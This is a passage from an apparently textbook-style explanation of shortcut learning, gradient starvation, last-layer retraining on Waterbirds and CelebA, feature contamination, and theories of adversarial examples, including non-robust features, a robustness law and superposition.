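| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

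In simulations, the full network with 100 coordinates also learned XOR when exceptions were common enough. Some hidden units then computed XOR while others still computed the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no proof for this case.

### How complexity and correlation interact

The XOR theorem fixes the complexity of both features. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied this complexity in experiments with two-layer networks. Their main features were parities, which are products of several $\pm1$ coordinates. Gradient descent takes longer to learn a parity of more coordinates, and they used this learning time as their measure of complexity.

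Both a feature's complexity and its correlation with the label scale its signal at the start of training. With $n$ coordinates, adding two coordinates to a parity divides its initial signal by roughly $n$. Imperfect correlation multiplies a shortcut's signal by $2q-1$, where $q$ is the probability that the shortcut agrees with the label. Suppose there are 50 coordinates, the core feature is a parity of four, and the shortcut is a parity of two that agrees with the label only 60% of the time. Ignoring constants, the shortcut's initial signal is $50 \times 0.2 = 10$ times as strong as the core feature's. Even a weakly correlated shortcut can therefore be learned first if it is simple enough.

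After the network has learned the shortcut, its progress on the core feature depends less on the shortcut's complexity and more on the fraction of examples that are exceptions to it, $\varepsilon$. In Qiu, Kuang and Goel's simplified analysis, the shortcut multiplies the signal for the core feature by $4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. This factor is 0.19 with 5% exceptions and 0.04 with 1%. The first value is close to the result of the earlier example with 100 images. In the experiments, the shortcut's correlation with the label had little effect on the time needed to learn the core feature until the correlation passed a threshold, after which the time rose steeply. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay.

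Even when only 1% of examples were exceptions, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. This is consistent with the XOR theorem, which covers training only up to a fixed time and requires exceptions to become ever rarer. Both studies used a continuous supply of new examples, so the networks could not memorise the exceptions. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that when data was limited, slower learning of the core feature led to worse final performance.

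Networks sometimes learn a shortcut and the core feature together, rather than learning the shortcut first in a separate phase. With staircase functions, in which each term builds on the previous one, networks learned parts of both at the same time.

### Can one bias explain both success and failure?

Some researchers argue that networks generalise well and fall for shortcuts for the same reason. The argument has four premises:

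1. Among the features that fit the training data, training favours simple ones.
2. On new data from the same source, simple features that predicted the training labels usually still work, whereas complicated coincidences do not.
3. Some simple features predict the labels only under the conditions in which someone collected the data.
4. Once such a feature fits most examples, the network learns more complex core features slowly or not at all.

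Together they imply that the same tendency can raise ordinary test accuracy and lower accuracy under distribution shift. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term gradient starvation, had already described both effects. It argued that starvation helps a network generalise by making it ignore the peculiarities of individual examples, but also makes it miss rare, very informative features.

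The third premise concerns datasets. The coloured digits satisfy it by construction, and the hair photographs by selection. The starvation results support the fourth premise, although how far the core feature falls behind depends on the exceptions to the shortcut and the training time.

The second premise often holds, but not always. In Shah and colleagues' data with a simple but imperfect feature, the preference for simplicity lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, even though test conditions matched training. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also do harm when groups are equally represented and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for a network than another's.

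The first premise is the hardest to assess because "simple" has several meanings, as it does in research on the order of learning. Mingard and colleagues' evidence for good generalisation concerned functions with short descriptions, whereas Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of pieces in a decision boundary, and Qiu, Kuang and Goel measured it by learning time. In Hermann and colleagues' images, a larger circle was more available than a smaller one. A preference for short descriptions does not explain that result, because a rule based on the larger circle's colour is no shorter than one based on the smaller circle's colour.

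Which features are easy to learn also depends on the network and its data. The preference for strong features was nearly absent in linear models and increased with depth. ResNet-50 classified images mostly by texture after training on ordinary ImageNet, and mostly by shape after training on the repainted version. But on Shah and colleagues' datasets, very different architectures all relied on the same feature, perhaps because the features differed so much in complexity. To explain a preference between features as close in complexity as texture and shape, we need a way to predict which one a given network will learn more easily from given data. If the only evidence that texture is simpler is that the network used it, the explanation is circular.

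## Whether the reliable features are missing or unused

A classifier that relies on backgrounds will probably misclassify a photograph of a duck in a forest. It may never have formed a core feature, such as the shape of the duck's bill, because the background already predicted most of the training labels. Or it may have formed one but given it too little weight in the final decision. The second fault is much easier to repair, because most of the network can stay unchanged.

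### Waterbirds

The usual dataset for studying this question is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
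|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that responds only to the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95.0%. The 240 it gets wrong are all the waterbirds over land and all the landbirds over water, so its accuracy on both groups is zero. The test set splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, but researchers usually report an average that weights each group by its share of the training set, so this classifier would still score 95%. They therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

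Real networks can come close to this extreme. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training a ResNet-50 early, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. When they trained another until it classified every training image correctly, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose someone freezes every layer except the last, then trains a new last layer on equal numbers of images from all four groups, so the background gives no information about the bird.

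If the core feature is missing, the last hidden layer responds only to the background. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on land then produce the same distribution of activations, so any last layer classifies the same share $p$ of both groups as waterbirds. Its accuracy is $p$ on the waterbirds and $1-p$ on the landbirds. One of these is at most 50%, so no new last layer can raise worst-group accuracy above chance.

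Now suppose the network formed the core feature but gave it too little weight. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for a land background, let $c$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let the output be $3s + c$, where a positive value means "waterbird". A waterbird on land gets $-3 + 1 = -2$, which is wrong. Training on balanced groups should shrink the weight on $s$, since $s$ no longer helps predict the label. Worst-group accuracy should then approach that of a network trained without the shortcut. If the core feature is present but noisy, this accuracy should lie between chance and that level.

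### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran this test in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained each network normally, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one by logistic regression on validation data, using every example from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. They repeated the fit with ten random subsets and averaged the weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute values let the new layer drop unneeded features.

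Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used the celebrity photographs from the hair-colour task (CelebA) and two text datasets. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

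| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On Waterbirds, 92.9% is far above the 50% limit for a missing feature and close to the 91.9% that a whole network reached after training on a similar dataset with balanced backgrounds. The average fell on all four datasets because the shortcut helps on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such a trade-off exists in regression.

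These networks had been pretrained, the image classifiers on ImageNet and the language models on books and Wikipedia. The image classifiers may therefore have had useful bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, using images similar to those in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Each image had a 0 or 1 above a harder picture of another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck, and the harder picture determined the label.

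When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. A new last layer could still recover the class of the lower digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but not the class of the vehicle. When the upper digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, on all three datasets a new last layer did almost as well as a network trained on the lower pictures alone. So a small share of exceptions was enough for the vehicle feature to form, which fits the gradient starvation account.

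### Decodable features and used features

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's hidden activations to see what information they contain. In the networks with 0% worst-group accuracy, a probe could identify the lower digit even though the network's predictions followed the upper one. This is possible because a probe has its own weights. If a network's output is $3s + 0c$, a probe can still recover $c$ perfectly, even though changing $c$ doesn't change the output. A successful probe shows that a last layer could use the feature, but not that the existing one does.

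A probe can also give a misleading result about what the hidden layer contains. A probe for bird type fitted to the original Waterbirds training images can reach 95% accuracy by using the background, so it needs balanced data. Some easy features can also be decoded from an untrained network's random activations, so Kirichenko and colleagues used a further baseline to check that their networks had learned something about the lower pictures.

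To find out whether a network uses a feature, we have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. With its original last layer, a network trained on images where the background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94.0% on images with grey backgrounds. A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network therefore used the bird, but the background outweighed it. This case resembles $3s + c$ more than $3s + 0c$, and the outputs on Waterbirds images were close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

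Removing a feature from an image is not always neutral. For example, blacking out the upper digit in the stacked images leaves an area that looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network may therefore still be responding to the upper half.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel examined two-layer networks trained on their parity and staircase tasks. Some hidden units had large weights on the shortcut's inputs and others on the core feature's inputs. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by reducing the weights from the shortcut units. The network kept its representation of the shortcut even after it had learned the core feature well.

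### How much group information retraining needs

Kirichenko and colleagues' method requires group labels for some of the data. In 2023 Tyler LaBonte, Vidya Muthukumar and Abhishek Kumar reported that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain this apparent benefit in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

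Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, neural collapse. They had suspected that the majority group would dominate the class averages and bias the last layer, whereas the activations for held-out images would not have collapsed and might allow a better maximum-margin boundary. But the activations had not collapsed even after three times the usual training, and the new last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

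Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training and held-out data. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Retraining the last layer on data with a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with that ratio, most closely on CivilComments. We would expect this if imbalance affects the last layer's weights much more than the features below.

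Methods that don't use group labels can still balance the groups indirectly. For example, only about 15% of the CelebA photographs show blond hair, so giving both hair colours equal weight more than triples the weight of blond men, the smallest group. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\, e^{-\gamma \hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, $\beta_y$ balances the classes, and $\gamma$ is adjustable. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at $\hat p = 0.1$ counts 30 times as much as one from the same class at 0.95. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to have low values of $\hat p$, so this improves the balance between groups.

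Class balancing cannot help on MultiNLI, where the classes are already the same size. No version of class-balanced retraining beat ordinary training there, although Kirichenko and colleagues' group-balanced retraining had raised worst-group accuracy by almost nine points. Equal group sizes are not always best either. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead calculates a weight for each example, which is computationally feasible because only the last layer is retrained.

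### When larger networks do worse on minority groups

Larger networks often have lower average test error but can have higher worst-group error. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA with a loss that gave each group the same total weight. The narrowest network did not fit all of its training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all of it had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

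The same happened on Waterbirds with a linear classifier that used random nonlinear combinations of a frozen network's features. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, and at best 42.4% with enough combinations to fit every training image. Both cases used the same frozen features, so a missing core feature can't explain the increase.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend to fit the data in the way that requires the least memorisation. One of their simulations had 3,000 training examples, of which 90% agreed with a nearly noise-free shortcut. The core feature was so noisy that the best rule based on it alone would be right about 84% of the time. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that follows the core feature has to memorise roughly 480 examples. Each memorised example adds to the length of the weight vector, so the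 minimum-norm solution uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. Memorising them doesn't help with new exceptions, because the memorised details are specific to individual training examples.

A small model cannot memorise the examples where the shortcut fails. These examples carry half of the total weight in the loss, so the shortcut is right for only the other half, while the core feature is right for 84%. But once a model can fit every example, the example weights lose their effect. With logistic loss, a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary whether or not the examples are weighted differently.

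Discarding majority examples changes the solution. If only 300 majority examples remain alongside the 300 exceptions, a model that uses the shortcut must still memorise 300 examples, while one that uses the core feature must memorise only about 95. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that a large enough linear model can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds where a small one stays below a quarter, but the theorem applies only when exceptions make up at most one in 2,001 examples.

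Larger models can also help, as they did in the simulations when the groups were balanced or the shortcut was noisier than the core feature. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training without group weights and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of their settings. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. A pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. Without pretraining, size made little difference.

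These results are compatible because Sagawa and colleagues also found that, without group weights, worst-group error was high at every model size, so small models had no advantage over large ones. Pretraining may help by providing a less noisy core feature, which would leave fewer examples to memorise, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

Hill and colleagues later found the same weakness of weighting in a full-sized ResNet-50 and in BERT, a language model. When they gave minority groups more weight or sampled them more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell sharply during training. Weighting the classes had a similar effect on CelebA. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes then restored worst-group accuracy to about the best level reached by ordinary training with balanced classes. The network had therefore kept the useful features even though its predictions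 for the minority group had become much worse.

### Features contaminated by the background

Reweighting works if the last hidden layer still carries the core feature under the new conditions. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that it may not. They started with robust teacher networks such as CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned images. For each teacher, they trained a randomly initialised student with the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of the training images. They then fitted a linear classifier to each representation.

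The students were about as accurate as their teachers on ordinary test data, but less accurate under distribution shift. On the ImageNet-based tests, they closed only about half the gap in robustness between standard networks and the teachers. They did even worse on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet, which includes drawings and other styles.

Shortcuts in how the student reproduces the teacher's representation could explain this gap. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain it, because any correlation with the label in the teacher's representation should affect teacher and student equally. However, a student can match the teacher on training images without computing its features in the same way. If the teacher has a feature for ducks and every duck in the training set is on water, the student can partly imitate that feature by detecting water. The experiment does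 show that a good target representation is not enough.

Their theory describes a different mechanism, which needs no correlation between background and label. In a two-layer network of rectified linear units, each hidden unit tends to become active mainly for one class. Let $z_j$ be the strength of a background feature, which during training lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the label. For a unit with weights $w$ that favours the positive class, training pushes the weight on this feature in proportion to

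$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{y=+1} - \mathbf{1}_{y=-1})\,\mathbf{1}_{w\cdot x \ge 0}\; z_j\big]$$

where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classes are equally common, $z_j$ averages 0.5, and the unit is active for all positive examples and a tenth of the negative ones. The positive examples contribute 0.25 and the negative ones subtract only 0.025, so the weight grows. In a linear network every unit passes on its value for every example, so both contributions are 0.25 and cancel.

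The unit now adds core and background evidence together and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the core feature contributes 0.6 and the background 0.8, the unit outputs 1.4. If a distribution shift reverses the background's contribution, the sum is $-0.2$ and the unit outputs zero, so no new last layer can recover the core evidence from that unit. In the theorem, training loss becomes very small while the loss under shift stays large, even with weight decay.

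This calculation relies on background features with a non-zero average. If $z_j$ averaged zero, the push would be close to zero. The theorem also assumes a severe shift that reverses all the background features at once. In deep networks the evidence is mostly indirect. The students' units did become active for only a few classes, and they distinguished classes less well under shift, but other mechanisms could produce both results. In a more direct test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added red pixels to CIFAR-10 images in a way that was unrelated to the label, and the colours then showed up in visualisations of the network's features.

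### Matching failures to explanations

Underweighting of the reliable features best explains most of the failures on Waterbirds and CelebA, because training a new last layer removed most of those failures. The results on images with a digit stacked above a vehicle fit the hypothesis that the reliable features are missing, but only when the digit predicted the label perfectly.

The preference for texture over shape seems to involve both missing and unused features. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet images, the share of shape answers rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on them. Retraining the last layer thus produced about a fifth of the difference between the two networks. The rest apparently required features the original network had not formed, or had formed in a way that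 a linear layer could not use.

The failures of CLIP's students don't fit either hypothesis neatly. The students' core features worked on ordinary test images, so those features were neither missing nor badly underweighted there. Waterbirds is an easier case because its test set contains the same four groups as the training set, in different proportions. A probe's success on those groups is weak evidence that it would work on a drawing of a duck, because the same hidden units may respond differently to the drawing.

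## Adversarial examples and the features behind them

CLIP's students lost accuracy when tested on drawings instead of photographs, which is an obvious change. In Croce and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got every image wrong after changes that a person would hardly notice. Its features had worked on the unaltered images, so the question is why such small changes make them fail.

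### What makes a change adversarial

An adversarial example is an image $x$ plus a permitted change $\delta$ that makes the network's answer wrong. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little without the set of permitted changes. This set usually limits either the total length of $\delta$ or the largest change to any single colour value. The two limits are not interchangeable, since shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total length of 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 in the earlier comparison.

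Random noise can do far less damage than an attack of the same length. Suppose the network's output is nearly linear around an image, with gradient $g$. An attacker who can move the image a distance $\varepsilon$ moves it along $g$, which changes the output by $\varepsilon\|g\|$. Noise of the same length spreads over all 3,072 dimensions of the image, so it typically changes the output by only $\varepsilon\|g\|/\sqrt{3072}$, about 55 times less. In natural distribution shift, no attacker chooses the change and its length is not limited.

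### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples come from patterns in the data. These patterns predict the label on new images, but tiny changes to an image can reverse them. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as flaws of the network, caused by high-dimensional inputs or too little data.

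Their definitions cover two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ from the input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, whether or not a network computes it. A feature is $\rho$-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

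A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any $\gamma$.

For example, suppose one input value equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 100 values each equal 0.2 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may shift every value by up to 0.4. The first value has a usefulness of 0.90, which drops to 0.50 under attack. The scaled sum of the other 100 has a usefulness of 0.89, which the attack reverses to $-0.89$. The best classifier for ordinary data combines both and is 99.2% accurate, but its accuracy falls to about 10% under attack. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first value is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Ordinary training favours the combined classifier because the loss depends only on unaltered inputs.

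To look for such features in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets, including one meant to contain only robust features. They took a network trained to resist attacks and recorded its last hidden layer's activations for each training image. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the training image's label. Any feature that the robust network ignored should then be unrelated to the label. A new network trained normally on these images did well on the original test images and kept a good part of its accuracy under attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

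For the opposite case, they chose a target class for each image, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled. The target was random in one version and depended on the true class in the other, so that every frog, for example, was relabelled "truck". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on the original test set, with its correct labels.

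| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result, because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would call every frog a truck and score close to zero. The score must come from the small adversarial changes, so those changes contain something that real trucks also have.

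This could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data would rely on similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the last kind of dataset, with perturbations made for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset.

### Replies and a test with other training methods

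The experiment shows that some adversarial examples exploit predictive features, but not that all do. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks and from which no network could learn a good classifier. These examples seem to be bugs that don't involve predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes.

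Gabriel Goh questioned whether the relabelled images had lost their robust features. In the version with random targets, robust features could leak a little information about the target, and Goh found that this leak alone gives a small amount of test accuracy. It can't explain the results of the other version, where robust features indicate the wrong class. Goh also noticed that the formal definition of useful, fragile features includes odd cases, such as the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. This sum is useful and fragile, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues answered that networks trained on such features would not have generalised in their experiment, but they conceded that the definition is looser than the idea behind it.

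*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether non-robust features are useful in general or only to classifiers trained on labels. When the same kinds of image were used with other training methods, such as filling in hidden patches, non-robust features were of little use, while robust features transferred well. Non-robust features therefore look more like shortcuts for one way of training than general properties of the objects. This narrows the original claim without refuting it, because a classifier trained on labels will still use any feature that predicts those labels. The paper also found that networks trained on robust features alone mostly failed under a stronger attack.

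### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small to be robust. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose inputs have a length of about 1 and the classes have outputs of $+1$ and $-1$. If $L = 1$, the input must change by at least 1 to move an output from 1 to 0, but if $L = 10$, a change of 0.1 might be enough.

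Their theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits the training set more closely than the noise would allow a perfect rule to. The model must have $p$ parameters of limited size, and its output must vary smoothly with them. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all of them, as happens for random points on a high-dimensional sphere. Then, with $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each and ignoring constants and logarithms,

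$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The bound comes from a counting argument. In $d$ dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ typically varies by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$ across the inputs, so the chance that one fixed function matches the noise in $n$ labels is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

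CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, so a constant near 1 needs about 150 million parameters, and with 1.5 million parameters the constant can't go below about 10. Fitting the labels alone takes far fewer parameters, as the small classifier with random labels showed. The 150 million figure is only a rough guide, because photographs don't fill all 3,072 dimensions. If they varied in only 300 directions, 15 million parameters might be enough. CIFAR-10 also has little label noise, which weakens the bound.

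Under these assumptions, a network must be large to fit the data smoothly, but size alone is not enough. Adding 150 million parameters to a fragile network in units that never affect its output leaves it computing the same fragile function, although the bound now permits a smooth one. The ordinary training loss has no term that favours the smoother fit.

Empirical studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger networks are more robust. *The Role of Over-Parameterization in Machine Learning* (Liu, 2024) summarises a theoretical analysis that attributes part of the conflict to how the weights are initialised. In that analysis, greater width improved robustness. Greater depth improved it with LeCun initialisation but reduced it with He initialisation and with neural tangent kernel scaling. This is probably because the signal shrinks at each layer under LeCun initialisation, and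 small changes to the input shrink with it. He initialisation prevents this by doubling the variance of the starting weights, which makes up for the signal that rectified linear units remove. The analysis concerns average robustness, so it may not predict how robust a network is to the worst permitted change to its input.

### Overlapping features and interference

Another explanation is superposition, the overlap between features in a layer that represents more of them than it has dimensions. If unit vectors $v_i$ are the feature directions and $a_i$ their activations, reading feature $j$ from the layer gives

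$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. A layer with two dimensions can hold three features at 120 degrees to one another, with $v_j\cdot v_i = -0.5$ for every pair. Increasing one feature by $\varepsilon$ then changes each of the other two readouts by $-0.5\varepsilon$. If features are rarely active together, this usually doesn't matter on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in ordinary data.

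Interference doesn't always cause errors. If the network only has to pick the strongest of those three features, their symmetry ensures that it picks correctly. Each readout equals 1.5 times the feature's own activation minus half the total of all three, and that total is the same for every readout. Errors are possible with four features at right angles in the plane. If the first is opposite the third and the second is opposite the fourth, the first two readouts are $a_1 - a_3$ and $a_2 - a_4$. Activations of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 give the right answer, feature 1. Raising the third activation to 0.2 lowers the first readout to 0.8, so the network picks feature 2, although feature 1 is still the strongest.

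Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a larger version of the same task. A linear network had to name the class with the most evidence after squeezing the evidence through a narrow layer. The true answer is known after any change, so no one has to judge whether an altered input still belongs to its class. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the best attack changes each input in proportion to

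$$v_i\cdot(w_k - w_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. In the example with four features, turning the first into the second calls for changes in the ratio $-1, +1, +1, -1$, so half of the attack goes to features that belong to neither class. Attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 would be perfect alignment and random directions scored 0.

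When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the overlap disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks only when the networks arranged their features similarly. Transferred attacks succeeded 5% of the time with independent inputs and 98% of the time with inputs whose correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples. But overlap is the only source of error in this task, because a network without it computes exactly the right rule. A network trained on photographs has other sources of error, including fragile patterns in the data.

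### Is interference the cause in real networks?

Stevinson and colleagues also put narrow layers before the output of vision transformers. They compared each attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In transformers without a narrow layer, strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

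These correlations describe the form of the attacks but don't measure how easily they succeed. Some of the agreement also arises because every class score is a weighted sum of the same few numbers. With only two dimensions, favouring a truck over a car largely determines how an attack changes the scores of the other eight classes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence from deep networks more indirect than the synthetic tests, and notes that robustness under attack stayed low and roughly flat even as ordinary accuracy varied. If overlap in the last layer were the main weakness, widening that layer should have improved robustness.

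The effect of overlap in a single layer also appears small. If $M$ features are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, overlap makes a readout at most $\sqrt{M/d}$ times as sensitive to a change of a given length in the activations. ResNet-18 reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, so this limit is only about 1.4. Overlap might still matter if it occurs in every layer and the effects multiply, since ten factors of 1.4 make almost 30.

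In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue for this kind of compounding and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when the features were rarer, and vulnerability to attack rose with the number stored, except for a dip when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

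In experiments with ResNet18 on ImageNet, robustness could be changed directly but superposition could only be estimated. The estimates used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. Activations from more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which suggests that their features overlap less. Adversarial images also activated more of these features. In the network's last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack, but only to 128 under a weaker, single-step attack.

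However, only the small-network experiments test whether superposition reduces robustness, which is a different claim from robustness reducing superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training similar small networks against attacks made them drop the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had defined. The networks then had fewer features to store, so overlap fell. The ResNet18 result could arise in this way even if non-robust features caused all of the vulnerability and overlap caused none.

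A decisive test would reduce the overlap between features in a full-sized network without changing the features themselves or the network's ordinary accuracy, then measure robustness. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) makes feature directions in language models more nearly perpendicular, but it does not answer that question. The causal link between overlap and robustness is well supported in small networks but not yet proven in large ones.

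### The dispute over single-meaning neurons

In October 2026, a related dispute began over how much superposition real networks contain. Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, which researchers had taken as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, where Gorton and Lewis also worked, disagrees. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that nearly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

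His best-known example is an image neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a V shape, since it also responds to foxes and pointed flames. In his account, a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and then develops responses to related ones. One language neuron, for example, responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. He also worries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that explaining part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. The same article reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7%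 of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. The two figures reflect different standards as well as better tools, and the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, such as whether it has a short description or plays one causal role. A neuron can pass one test and fail another, so the choice of test matters. For adversarial examples, a neuron's main function is probably the wrong thing to count, because attacks add up many weak responses that a description of the main function leaves out.

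Mixed neurons also don't establish whether a layer has superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that neurons can have several meanings even when there are no more features than neurons, as in the earlier layer with units for sky plus wing and sky minus wing. Conversely, 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions must overlap, even if each neuron has a single meaning. This overlap need not be arbitrary. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lay closest together, so Cammarata could be right about related meanings and attackers could still exploit the interference.

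### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the worst permitted version that an attack can find:

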